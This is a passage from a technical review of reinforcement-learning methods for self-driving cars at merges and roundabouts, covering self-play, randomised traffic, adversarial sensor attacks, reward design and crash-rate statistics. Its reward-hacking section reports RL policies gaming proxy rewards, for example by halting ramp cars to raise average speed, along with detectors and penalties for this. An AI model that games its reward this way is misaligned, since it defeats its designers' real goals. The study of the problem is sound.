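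The researchers examined every collision in the two recorded benchmarks. nuPlan had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes, and they attributed none to the policy. Nine came from bad starting positions or sensor noise, four involved pedestrians who could not react, and two involved other drivers who ran red lights. Waymax had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and they judged that the policy was at fault and could have avoided the crash in only five. Most of the others involved IDM cars that swerved into the ego vehicle or scenes that began with two road users already overlapping. The researchers made these judgements themselves, but they released videos of all the infractions, so others can check them.

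In a separate test, 50 copies of the policy, all set to drive cautiously, shared each simulated world. They averaged more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents, defined as any collision or departure from the road. For comparison, the paper gives one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for American drivers, and as many as one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco.

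The comparison with people is weaker than it looks, mainly because every simulated driver ran the same policy. The test also removed random variation in how the vehicles moved, and every driver made 15 decisions a second, so none was slow to react. The speed limit was 20 m/s (72 km/h), which rules out merging at normal motorway speeds.

The policy caused five avoidable collisions in Waymax. Each scene lasts eight seconds, so the whole benchmark contains about 98 hours of driving, or about 20 hours per avoidable collision. The recorded scenes include merges and unprotected turns and are probably harder than an average drive. Even so, 20 hours is too far below the self-play figure of 17.5 years for that figure to serve as an estimate of safety among other drivers.

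Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that they worked only in simulation and largely left out perception. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) have since extended self-play to models that learn the whole task, from processing sensor data to driving the car. They argue that recordings of human driving cover too few situations and often give a model no feedback on the results of its own actions.

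### Conventions that people do not share

Self-play rewards a driving policy for coordinating with copies of itself, so the policy can learn a rule that no human follows. In the merge game, for instance, training could settle on either car going first.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, found something close to this when they tried to reproduce GIGAFLOW's approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia. They set up 63 scenes at intersections and roundabouts in which a car on the main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither changed speed. No cars collided, but in 59% of the scenes the main-road car yielded to the car that should have waited. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed which car went first in only one scene, so the policy apparently wasn't using them. Yielding this way works between two copies of the policy, but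 a human on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

The policy ignored stop lines, unsurprisingly, because the training gave no penalty for crossing them. GIGAFLOW may do better, since Sisask and colleagues used a network about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's, and the version in these scenes had only 57 years of simulated driving. It scored between 17 and 29 on the three sets of CARLA routes, where GIGAFLOW scored between 92 and 99. Its rate of collisions with other vehicles on those routes was broadly similar to GIGAFLOW's, and much of the shortfall came from red lights, stop signs and wrong turns. In some of the red-light violations, the car had gone around the stop line through the oncoming lane, where the reward had no penalty. But on Waymax it collided in 2.2% of scenes, compared with 0.43% for GIGAFLOW.

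One remedy is to add a little human driving. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, warn that self-play can produce "alien" driving conventions. (One of them, Eugene Vinitsky, also worked on GIGAFLOW.) They first train a small model to imitate recorded drivers. They then freeze this model, τ, and train a new policy, π, by self-play with the loss

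L = L_PPO + λ · D_KL(τ ‖ π).

The first term is the usual PPO loss. The second measures how far the policy's action probabilities are from the human model's, averaged over the situations the policy encounters, and λ sets the weight of this term. The policy can still depart from human habits, but only if doing so earns enough reward.

The policies were tested on 10,000 recorded scenes in which all other road users repeated exactly what they did when recorded. Each self-play policy had about 63 years of simulated driving.

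| Training | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play and 10 minutes of human driving | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play and 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play and 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Self-play and 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Imitation method, 52 days of human driving | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Half an hour of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, and more data made little further difference. However, the policies left the road more often, which partly offsets the gain. Like ROSA-RL's recorded scenes, the test also gives little evidence that the policies can negotiate with other drivers, because replayed drivers never make room for them.

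The self-play baseline used a simpler reward than GIGAFLOW, giving 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. GIGAFLOW's extra reward terms, such as penalties for running red lights, already push the policy towards some human rules, so the results don't show that human data would help GIGAFLOW as much. *SPACeR* (2025) takes a similar approach to Cornelisse and colleagues, using a large model of human driving to reward human-like behaviour during self-play. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also suggest combining self-play with recorded driving, even though GIGAFLOW succeeded without human data.

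### Randomised traffic at a SUMO merge

Keeping a standard human-driver model and randomising its settings, a technique called domain randomisation, varies traffic with much less computation. Lin, Xie and Liu (2024), in *Autonomous Vehicle Decision and Control through Reinforcement Learning with Traffic Flow Randomization*, tried this at an on-ramp in SUMO. Training took about an hour on an ordinary graphics card.

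Each simulated driver had random values for five settings of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). The time headway ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, the top speed from 7.33 to 9.33 m/s, the maximum acceleration from 1.8 to 3.4 m/s² and the braking limit from 3.5 to 5.5 m/s². The exponent in the speed term, normally 4, ranged from 3.5 to 4.5. Drivers also varied randomly in how eagerly they changed lanes and how small a gap they would accept. Most values fell near the middle of each range.

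For comparison, they trained one policy in SUMO traffic with fixed settings and another in LimSim, a more detailed simulator in which cars near the ego vehicle plan a new path every half second. They then tested each policy in all three kinds of traffic, with 1,000 episodes per test. The table gives the share of episodes without a collision.

| Tested in | Trained in fixed traffic | Trained in LimSim | Trained in randomised traffic |
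|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed traffic | 98.5% | 76.4% | 91.6% |
| LimSim | 95.2% | 97.5% | 98.2% |
| Randomised traffic | 56.0% | 66.7% | 99.3% |

The policy trained in fixed traffic looked safe until the other drivers varied, and then it crashed in 44% of episodes. Training in the more detailed simulator didn't prevent this. The policy trained in randomised traffic had the best overall results. It even did slightly better in LimSim than the policy trained there, though the difference (18 crashes to 25) could be chance. In denser LimSim traffic, it still avoided collisions in 98.2% of episodes, while the policy trained in fixed traffic fell to 91.9%.

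Randomisation also had drawbacks. When tested in fixed traffic, the policy trained on varied traffic crashed in 8.4% of episodes, more than five times as often as the policy trained in fixed traffic. In LimSim, it crashed least of the three policies but earned the lowest average reward. The reward penalised jerky driving, stopping, uneven gaps and making the car behind brake, so the policy may have avoided collisions partly by driving less smoothly.

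Most of the benefit came from randomising top speed. When the researchers randomised only the other four IDM settings, the success rate in fully randomised traffic was just 65%. When they left out any one of those four instead, it stayed above 92%. The policy trained in fixed traffic had apparently come to rely on every driver aiming for 8.33 m/s, and a difference of up to 1 m/s was enough to make it fail more often.

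This is good evidence that uniform traffic produces brittle policies, but it also supports an objection to randomisation, because the researchers had to choose to vary top speed. If they had left it out, the other settings would have done little to reveal the weakness. Real drivers also differ in ways that none of these settings covers, such as looking at a phone or waving somebody in.

Defenders can reply that random settings sometimes prepare a policy for differences that nobody modelled. Sisask and colleagues varied how strongly each car responded to steering and acceleration commands by up to 10%, without giving the policy this information. Policies trained without this variation made no meaningful progress in CARLA, which has much more complex vehicle physics than the training simulator. GIGAFLOW goes further by randomising the simulated drivers' rewards, which produces behaviour that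 no researcher listed in advance, such as circling the block to avoid a difficult turn. Still, the researchers chose the reward terms and the two kinds of erratic driver, and a policy gets no practice with behaviour that these never produce.

### Training against an adversary

Random variation may seldom produce the situations that a particular policy handles badly. Adversarial training uses a second learning system, the adversary, to look for them. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied this to a left turn across oncoming traffic in SUMO. Their adversary alters the numbers that the policy receives about the traffic, as a faulty or hacked sensor might, rather than driving another car.

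At each step, the adversary sees the true situation and picks a target acceleration for the ego vehicle. A calculation then finds a small change to the observation, of at most ε for any input, that pushes the policy towards this acceleration. The adversary earns 1 point for a collision and nothing otherwise. If it were rewarded for lowering the policy's reward instead, it could succeed by making the car drive slowly. The collision reward also lets it plan several steps ahead, so that small errors add up to a crash.

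A policy that trains only on false observations may learn to respond poorly to true ones. Fan and colleagues therefore add two constraints. The policy's actions on true observations must have a low collision risk, as estimated by the adversary. Its actions on altered observations must also stay close to those it would take on true ones. Training enforces both constraints with Lagrange multipliers, as in the constrained merging study by Li, Yuan and colleagues.

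The researchers tested each method in 200 episodes. Without an attack, their policy always completed the turn. Under an attack with ε at 0.05, it succeeded 87.2% of the time, against 68.2% for the best earlier method. They reported this 19-percentage-point difference as a 27.9% improvement, which is the relative gain. Ordinary soft actor-critic fell from 100% to 6.5%, and a version with a safety constraint but no adversarial training fell to 4.8%. Constraints learned from accurate observations evidently gave little protection when the observations were wrong.

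The new policy still crashed in nearly 13% of episodes under this attack, and it did worse under a weaker one, succeeding in only 74.5% of episodes with ε at 0.03. An adversary with a limit of 0.05 could also use the weaker attack, so the strongest attack at 0.05 must be at least as damaging to the same policy. Either the policies differed between the two tests, or the adversary at 0.05 missed attacks that would have worked. A high success rate against one adversary therefore does not guarantee success against a better one. The study also does not show how the policy would handle an unusual driver whom it observes correctly.

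### Waymo and generated worlds

Companies also train in simulation, but they publish less about how well it works. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes two learning loops behind its driverless taxis. In the inner loop, the driving model trains by reinforcement learning in a simulator, and a model called the Critic evaluates its driving. In the outer loop, the Critic flags poor driving on real trips, and the company generates better alternatives to use as training data. Waymo tests the changes in simulation before putting them on the road.

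In 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which generates simulated camera and lidar data. It is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes. Waymo says engineers can use it to create events too rare to record in quantity, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. It says they can also replay a real encounter with a different decision, such as to see whether the car could have safely gone ahead instead of yielding. Whether to go or yield is the central question at a merge, but the simulation can answer it correctly only if the generated driver reacts as the real one would have.

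Waymo supports these descriptions with example scenes, not measurements. Its announcement gives no figures for how closely generated drivers match real ones, and its account of the learning loops doesn't compare the driving model with and without reinforcement learning. Waymo has published research on its crash record, but that record covers the whole system, so it can't show how much simulated training contributed.

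Two outside experts raised doubts in Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026). Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, objected to using simulated data to both build and validate these models, and said companies were not testing enough. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon, asked: "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?"

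Koopman's question applies to Waymo's design because the driving model, the simulator and the Critic all derive from one underlying model. If the underlying model wrongly predicts that lorry drivers will make room at merges, the simulator could generate lorries that do so, the driving model could learn to rely on it, and the Critic might fail to flag the error. The outer loop offers some protection because it adds data from real driving, but it can correct such an error only after a car has encountered the situation on the road.

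In reply, Waymo pointed Axios to its safety record and said that its internal tests showed unmatched realism. Waabi, another self-driving company, cited a "realism score" of 99.7% from its own comparison of simulated and real driving. However, a high average could still hide large errors in rare situations.

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) gives a more detailed public account of a generative driving simulator. OmniDreams learns from about 21,000 hours of driving video from 15 countries. Simulators that reconstruct recorded scenes, by contrast, struggle when the ego vehicle leaves the recorded route or researchers want to add something new. After each action by the policy, a separate program updates the positions of the road users, and OmniDreams generates the next camera images to match. Its developers gave extra weight to rare weather, construction zones and complex interactions because ordinary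 recordings contain too few of them. The model therefore trains more on those clips but gets no new examples, so the generated world is most likely to be wrong in the unusual situations that developers most want to test.

Realistic images also don't guarantee realistic negotiation. The other vehicles' paths in OmniDreams can come from a recording, in which case a driver on the main road will never slow down to let the ego vehicle in. Generating the images also takes a lot of computation. On one high-end graphics processor, OmniDreams generates 68 frames a second for a single camera, a little over twice real time for video at 30 frames a second. GIGAFLOW can give a policy vastly more practice because it generates no images.

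Companies that train this way don't rely on training alone. In Waymo's cars, a separate validation layer checks the driving model's planned path, and the company says that no amount of simulation can replace driverless experience on real roads. Plus (2026), which makes software for self-driving lorries, trains its driving model by self-play, but a safety layer checks every proposed path for collisions.

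## The case for using merges to study faulty rewards

A policy learns to do whatever earns a high reward, however varied the traffic. Sisask and colleagues' cars, for example, learned to dodge stop lines. Some researchers use simulated merges mainly to study failures of this kind. These studies need a flawed reward and a policy capable of exploiting the flaw, but the merge doesn't have to look much like a real road.

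The proxy reward is the measurable score that a policy trains on, and the true reward is a score for what the designers want. Outside a simulator, designers often can't calculate the true reward, so they use a proxy. In a simulator, researchers can define both, train a policy on the proxy and track how the true reward changes.

### How blocking a ramp can raise the average speed

Suppose the designers want short journeys and reward the average speed of all the vehicles. Twenty cars are on the motorway at 30 m/s and the ego vehicle is on the ramp. If it stops there for good, the average speed is (20 × 30 + 0)/21, or 28.6 m/s. If it merges and this slows all 21 cars to 26 m/s, the average is 26 m/s, so the ego vehicle earns a higher reward by blocking the ramp.

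Measuring journey times gives a different result. At 26 m/s, every car covers a 1.3 km stretch in 50 seconds. Blocking the ramp saves each motorway car a little under 7 seconds, or 133 seconds in total, so the average journey is longer if the ramp car takes more than about 183 seconds. If the ramp car never moves, the average keeps rising.

The same reward can work well in light traffic. With only five cars on the motorway, blocking the ramp gives an average speed of 25 m/s and merging gives 26 m/s, so merging earns the higher reward. A designer who tested the reward only in light traffic would see nothing wrong with it.

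Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found policies that block the ramp in this way. They used Flow's on-ramp merge, with the IDM controlling the human-driven cars. The policy controlled the acceleration of the automated cars, and it observed the position and speed of each one and of the cars directly ahead and behind. The researchers trained networks of different sizes with PPO, using average speed as the reward in place of commute time.

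Small networks learned to merge the automated cars into traffic, which slowed the other vehicles slightly. Larger networks stopped the automated cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because the motorway cars greatly outnumbered those on the ramp and no longer had to slow down for merging cars. It also raised the average commute time, because the stopped cars made no progress. The larger networks were better at maximizing the reward they were given, but that reward did not capture the intended goal.

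### Results for four traffic proxies

Pan and colleagues tried four faulty rewards in traffic, some at the merge and some at a bottleneck where four lanes narrow to two and then to one. The true reward favoured short commutes and gentle acceleration.

| Flaw in the proxy reward | Did the true reward drop? | Was the drop sudden? |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
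| Average speed replaces commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |

The two penalties that are too small are errors of weight, because the reward contains the right things in the wrong proportions. Replacing commute time with speed is an error of measurement. Measuring speed only near the merge is an error of scope. A city makes the same kind of error when it monitors only its highways and pushes congestion onto local streets.

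The harmless acceleration proxy shows that a flawed reward doesn't always lead to bad behaviour. Pan and colleagues also tested five faulty rewards outside traffic, in simulations of a pandemic, insulin treatment and an Atari game. Only two of the five lowered the true reward, so traffic was unusually prone to the problem.

They call the sudden drops phase transitions, a term borrowed from physics, where water stays liquid as it cools and then freezes at a particular temperature. Here the policy's capability corresponds to the temperature. Behaviour stays much the same up to some network size. Above that size, the policy switches to a different strategy, the proxy reward jumps and the true reward collapses. Someone who had tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning of the collapse.

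Part of this suddenness may come from the merge itself. A car either joins the motorway or doesn't, so a policy has few intermediate strategies to pass through. Capabilities other than network size can also cause trouble. In another traffic test, the researchers kept the network the same but let the policy choose its acceleration more precisely. The proxy reward stayed about level while the true reward fell.

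The problematic policies were also hard to detect without knowing the true reward. Pan and colleagues tested three simple detectors that compared how each policy chose accelerations with how a trusted policy did. For the average-speed proxy, the trusted policy was a tiny network with four hidden units, and 7 of the 23 policies under test were problematic. The best detector ranked a problematic policy above an acceptable one 71% of the time. The other two did so 53% and 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

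### A definition based on ordinary driving

Average speed looks like a sensible proxy because, in ordinary traffic, faster cars do reach their destinations sooner. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases a definition of reward hacking on this observation. The definition starts with a base policy that represents ordinary behaviour, which at the on-ramp is a network trained to imitate IDM drivers.

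A reward counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. This excludes rewards unrelated to the goal. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns a lower true reward than the base policy. This is a clear threshold for failure, since below it the designers would have done better to keep the base policy.

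Laidlaw and colleagues found that average speed passes this test at the merge. Pan and colleagues had reported a negative correlation between the same two quantities, the only negative one they found. The results are compatible because they describe different behaviour. Pan and colleagues compared whole runs by policies in training, where the runs with the highest average speed were probably those in which the ramp cars stood still. Laidlaw and colleagues compared moments of ordinary driving, in which cars hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely. A proxy will therefore look sound to a designer who checks it against recordings of normal traffic, even if it fails badly once a policy starts to exploit it.

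### Penalising unfamiliar situations

If the proxy is trustworthy only in ordinary situations, one remedy is to discourage the policy from leaving them. Laidlaw and colleagues do this with a policy's occupancy measure, μ, which is the share of its time that it spends in each combination of situation and action, with later moments counting for less. Training then maximises

J_proxy(π) − λ√χ², where χ² = E_π[μ_π/μ_base] − 1.

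J_proxy(π) is the policy's expected proxy reward, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The ratio μ_π/μ_base is large wherever the new policy spends far more time than the base policy does.

We can see how √χ² treats a blocked ramp by dividing all driving into "stopped on the ramp" and "everything else". If the base policy is stopped 0.1% of the time, a policy that is stopped 0.2% of the time has a √χ² of about 0.03, which hardly matters. A policy that is stopped half the time has a √χ² of 15.8, about 500 times as large.

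Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the gain in true reward over the base policy is at least

(1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √(1 − r²) × √χ²],

with both gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy. If r is 0.8, the policy that blocks the ramp half the time has 9.5 standard deviations deducted, so its proxy reward would have to improve by more than that before the formula promised any real improvement. The formula promises nothing about situations that the base policy never visits.

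Nobody can list every traffic situation, so the software trains a second network to distinguish the new policy's driving from the base policy's. The more confidently the second network can tell them apart at a given moment, the larger the penalty. The table shows the true reward at the on-ramp, in thousands, and numbers closer to zero are better. Each figure is the median of five training runs.

| Policy | True reward (thousands) |
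|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 |
| Trained on the proxy, no penalty | −57.38 |
| Trained on the proxy, penalty on unusual actions | −1.29 |
| Trained on the proxy, penalty on unusual occupancy | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

Training on average speed without a penalty gave a result 25 times worse than the base policy's. With the best penalty, the same faulty reward produced about 84% of the improvement that training on the true reward did. The faulty reward evidently contained plenty of useful information, but it was difficult to use that information without exploiting the reward's flaw.

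The evidence that occupancy is the right thing to penalise is weaker. A simpler penalty, which compares only how the two policies choose actions in the same situation, did nearly as well at the merge. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that small differences in action can add up to very different situations. Their insulin simulation supports this, but the merge results barely do. One version of the occupancy penalty had a good median, −1.34, but a standard deviation of 22.6 across its five runs, which is about what one would see if four runs merged properly and the fifth blocked the ramp.

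For each type of penalty, the researchers also reported the strength that gave the highest true reward. Designers with only a proxy reward couldn't choose the strength that way.

### Preparing for the worst reward

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) allows for more uncertainty about the true reward. The designers know the proxy and assume a value for its correlation with the true reward, but many different true rewards would fit both. The method trains the policy to do as well as possible under whichever of these rewards is worst for that policy.

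The correlation hardly restricts this opponent in situations that the base policy seldom visits, so it can assign unreasonably large losses there. A second version of the method therefore allows only rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between vehicles.

The next table compares the methods at the on-ramp. The reference policy comes from Laidlaw and colleagues' published code. The scores are on a different scale from those above, and the worst-case columns are in standard deviations, with the reference policy at zero.

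| Method | True reward | Worst case, any reward | Worst case, weighted sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −1,004 | 0 | 0 |
| Occupancy penalty (Laidlaw and colleagues) | −666 | −19,600 | −0.83 |
| Same penalty, second network trained longer | −799 | −13,500 | −0.45 |
| Worst-case training | −750 | −268 | −0.06 |
| Worst-case training, weighted sums only | −675 | −11,900 | −0.12 |

Worst-case training reduced the largest possible loss by a factor of about 70, but it gave a lower true reward than the older penalty. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how plausible the opponent's choice of reward is. The loss of 19,600 standard deviations comes from rewards that no road authority would plausibly want. When the reward is limited to weighted sums of sensible features, every method's worst case is within one standard deviation of the reference policy, and worst-case training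 has a much smaller advantage. All the worst cases in the table are below zero, so none of the methods guaranteed an improvement.

The method is also sensitive to the assumed correlation. Liu and colleagues trained policies at nine values of r, from 0.1 to 0.9. Only those at 0.3 and 0.4 earned more true reward than the reference policy, and the other seven earned less. The older penalty beat the reference at seven of nine matching settings. However, Liu and colleagues picked 0.3 by its worst-case score, without looking at the true reward, as real designers could.

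### Flaws in published driving rewards

Researchers deliberately built the flaws into the on-ramp rewards. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) looked for unintended flaws in rewards that other researchers had used. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined 10 closely, usually writing to the authors for missing details.

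One check compares two trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. Almost anybody would prefer the car to stay parked, but of the nine rewards that allowed the calculation, seven gave the crash a higher total.

A finer check asks how much risk a reward tolerates. Let p be the probability of a crash at which driving and staying parked have the same expected score:

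score(parked) = (1 − p) × score(success) + p × score(crash).

If a policy crashes less often than p, the reward favours driving over staying parked. Knox and colleagues converted the p of each of nine rewards into a distance per crash and compared it with estimates for human drivers. Even under the strictest reward, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American and still score better than a parked car. One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply.

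The rewards in 13 of the 19 papers also included terms that favoured particular ways of driving instead of measuring what the designers cared about. Examples include a bonus for keeping to the centre of the lane and a penalty for changing lanes. The lane-change penalty discourages pointless weaving, but it also discourages moving away from a driver who is behaving erratically.

### The same check on a roundabout

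In *Self-Awareness Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Road Traffic Junction Driving*, Cao and Yun (2022) trained policies on a two-lane roundabout in highway-env. The ego vehicle starts 125 metres away and has 13 seconds to take the second exit. It earns 0.5 for driving at top speed and 1 for arriving, and it loses 1 for a crash and 0.05 for each lane change. The paper doesn't say whether the vehicle gets the 0.5 once or at every step, which makes a big difference to its total reward.

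If the car gets the reward for speed once and we ignore lane changes, a successful trip scores 1.5, a crash after reaching top speed scores −0.5 and staying parked scores 0. Driving and parking then have the same average score when the probability of a crash is 0.75, so the reward favours driving even if the car crashes in nearly three attempts out of four. For a trip of about 200 metres, that is roughly one crash for every 170 metres driven.

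If the car instead gets 0.5 every second, a crash after five seconds at top speed scores 2.5 − 1 = 1.5, so even a certain crash is better than staying parked. Results from an intersection in the same paper weakly support this per-second reading. There, a crash lost the car 5 points, and top speed and arrival earned 1 each. The PPO policy crashed in 64% of test episodes and never froze, although it would have scored higher by staying put if it could earn the speed bonus only once.

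In 10,000 test episodes at the roundabout, PPO crashed in 20.5% and reached the exit in 74.4%. Another standard algorithm, A2C, crashed in only 7.2% but reached the exit in 46.4%, and it ran out of time in nearly all the rest. With a one-off speed bonus, PPO would average about 1.0 points and A2C about 0.7, so PPO would score higher despite crashing almost three times as often.

Cao and Yun are not unusual in this. The reward that Bouton and colleagues used for dense merging penalizes a crash only as much as it rewards a success, so it breaks even at a crash rate of 50%. The obvious fix is a bigger penalty. For a reward that gives 1.5 for success to favour parking whenever the crash rate exceeds one in a million, the crash penalty would need to be about 1.5 million. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued that penalties of that size make training extremely erratic. Knox and colleagues suggest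 starting with a small penalty and raising it as the policy improves.

A car may stop because its reward is faulty or because it has failed to learn what the reward favours. Knox and colleagues propose telling these apart by working out the score for the same trip without the bad behaviour. In Cao and Yun's roundabout tests, a plain DQN froze or ran out of time in 51% of episodes, sometimes sitting at the entry when it seemed safe to go. Entering would have scored higher than waiting, so the DQN had failed to learn what its reward favoured. Freezing fell to 3% when Cao and Yun gave it a better network that could concentrate on the most relevant vehicles. At Pan and colleagues' ramp, merging would have scored lower than stopping, and a better network made things worse.

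### How far the on-ramp result reaches

These experiments can't show how often reward hacking happens in ordinary driving research, because the researchers set up the conditions for it. Pan and colleagues chose rewards with known flaws. Laidlaw and colleagues adjusted their training settings partly to make sure that reward hacking would occur when there was no penalty, so that they would have something to prevent. Knox and colleagues examined ordinary research and found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in it.

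Knox and colleagues suspect that this is because designers had already removed the worst ones by trial and error. All eight research teams that described their methods to them had adjusted the reward until the policy behaved acceptably. That offers some protection, but they also suspect that designers usually train the final policy for longer than the policies used for tuning. This is risky because, as Pan and colleagues' phase transitions show, a reward that seems fine with a weaker policy can fail with a stronger one.

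Reliance on the IDM is a more specific weakness. In the worked example with 20 motorway cars, blocking the ramp gives a higher reward than merging only if merging would slow everyone by more than about 1.4 m/s. How much simulated drivers slow down depends on the IDM's settings, so those settings partly determine whether the loophole exists. The base policy also imitates the IDM. Real drivers sometimes stop at the end of a ramp in heavy traffic, and a base policy that included this behaviour would make stopping less unusual and weaken the penalty. The claim that the simulation needn't be realistic is therefore only partly right, because an unrealistic merge can show that this kind of failure is possible, but not at what traffic density or network size it would begin.

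The task is also closer to managing traffic than to driving. The reward covers every vehicle, so sacrificing one car for the others can increase it. A car rewarded for its own progress would gain nothing by waiting on the ramp forever. This exact failure matters more for a company running a large fleet, or a city trying to smooth traffic with automated cars, than for a single vehicle. The three on-ramp studies also leave collisions out of their true rewards, so they provide no direct evidence about crashes.

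Several of the lessons don't depend on how realistic the merge is. The calculations for the blocked ramp and the parked car take a few minutes and require no training, so a designer can do them before choosing a reward. A test should also include a measure that the policy wasn't trained on and cover individual vehicles as well as averages, because 20 fast cars can keep the average speed high while another car is stationary. The designer needs to run the test again after any increase in network size, training time or precision of control.

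Other researchers can repeat these checks only if a paper describes its reward in full. Of the 10 papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, only one thoroughly described the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end an episode. Without those details, as with the speed bonus at Cao and Yun's roundabout, a reader can't tell whether a policy that crashes has maximised its reward.

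## The case for measuring rare collisions first

A policy with a well-designed reward can still crash. Some researchers think we should measure how often this happens before claiming that one training method or safety layer is safer than another. In their view, we can learn little from a crash-free test until we know how many episodes it contained and how often those episodes included the dangerous situations of real traffic. Much of the work behind this view comes from Henry Liu, Shuo Feng and their colleagues at the University of Michigan.

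### What a test without collisions shows

Suppose a policy crashes with probability p in each episode, and the outcome of one episode doesn't affect another. The chance of getting through n episodes without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

Any policy with a higher crash rate would have less than a 5% chance of such a clean record.

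| Episodes, all without a collision | 95% upper bound on the crash rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 90 | 3.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 3 million | One in a million |

An upper bound of 0.3% on the collision rate still allows a car that merges twice a day to crash about every six months. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million episodes if none contains a collision, and about 4.7 million if one does.

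The formula counts independent episodes. If a test of 1,000 episodes replays the same 50 recorded scenes without variation, it contains only 50 independent episodes, and the bound is 5.8%. The bound also applies only to traffic like that in the test. If the simulated drivers never accelerate into a merging car, even 3 million collision-free episodes provide no evidence about safety around a driver who does.

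### Episode counts in recent papers

Some recent roundabout studies fall far short of these numbers. *CRRL* (2026), which studies how a self-driving system can recover after getting into trouble, compares its methods over 20 roundabout episodes each. Even if all 20 had been free of collisions, the upper bound on the collision rate would be 14%. The paper also compares two of the policies without help from the recovery system, using six episodes for one and seven for the other.

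The full roundabout system built by Li, Zhang and colleagues apparently succeeded in 77 of 80 episodes, so its true failure rate could be as high as 9%. Even if the car ran out of time without a collision in all three failures, the true collision rate could still be as high as 3.7%.

They also fixed the random seed, which determines the random choices made in training. This makes the experiment repeatable but doesn't show how much the result depends on those choices. Testing one trained policy is enough to judge that policy, but a claim about the training method needs several training runs. Even if three runs all produce safe policies, the share of runs that would produce unsafe ones could be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. *Ramp Metering Control via Hybrid State Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains a controller to limit the rate at which cars enter a motorway simulated in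 SUMO, uses one training run for each design and acknowledges that varying the traffic between episodes is no substitute for repeating the training.

A collision-free test record is weaker evidence of safety when the policy was chosen as the best of many. A policy that crashes in 3% of episodes has about a 6% chance of completing 90 episodes without a collision. If a team tests ten such policies, the chance that at least one has no collisions is roughly even. Testing the chosen policy again on new episodes would remove this bias.

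Some papers don't report collisions separately. *Z-Merge* (2025), which also uses SUMO, counts a merge as successful if the car neither crashes nor stops, so readers can't calculate the collision rate from the success rate alone. The survey by Tian and colleagues accepts fewer collisions as verification that a method addresses safety, but its criterion doesn't specify how many episodes the comparison needs.

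### From road miles to simulated miles

The same arithmetic had already changed the debate about road testing. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) started from a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles (443 million km) without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph.

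To estimate the death rate of self-driving cars to within 20%, a fleet would have to drive until about 96 people had died. At human drivers' death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for a hundred cars. Injuries and reported crashes are much more common, so a few million miles without any would be enough to put an upper limit on how often they happen. But Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test-driving alone before putting the cars on sale.

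Commercial fleets have since driven much further, but Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues wrote in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* in December 2025 that very few companies had enough mileage for statistical testing. Only Waymo, their employer, had published enough data for others to run the tests. The paper also describes how where a fleet drives affects the comparison. One driverless fleet in San Francisco began in areas where people crashed less often than the county average. After its commercial launch, it drove in areas where the human crash rate was over 30% above that average.

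At the speed and price of GIGAFLOW's training, simulating 443 million km of driving would take less than three days and cost about $2,200. But researchers would learn little about how a policy drives among people from a clean record among copies of itself. Simulating a car's full software is also far slower. Researchers therefore need to learn more from each episode.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous behaviour more frequent in the test, then corrects for this when calculating the crash rate. Suppose that one circulating driver in 10,000 suddenly accelerates as the ego vehicle enters a roundabout, and that the policy crashes in 20% of these encounters and in no others. Its true crash rate is then 2 in 100,000. An ordinary test of 10,000 episodes would contain about one such driver and would have an 82% chance of containing no crashes.

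Now let the other driver accelerate in half of the episodes. A test of 1,000 episodes contains about 500 dangerous encounters and 100 crashes. The raw crash rate is 10%, but each crash gets a weight equal to the real frequency of the behaviour divided by its frequency in the test:

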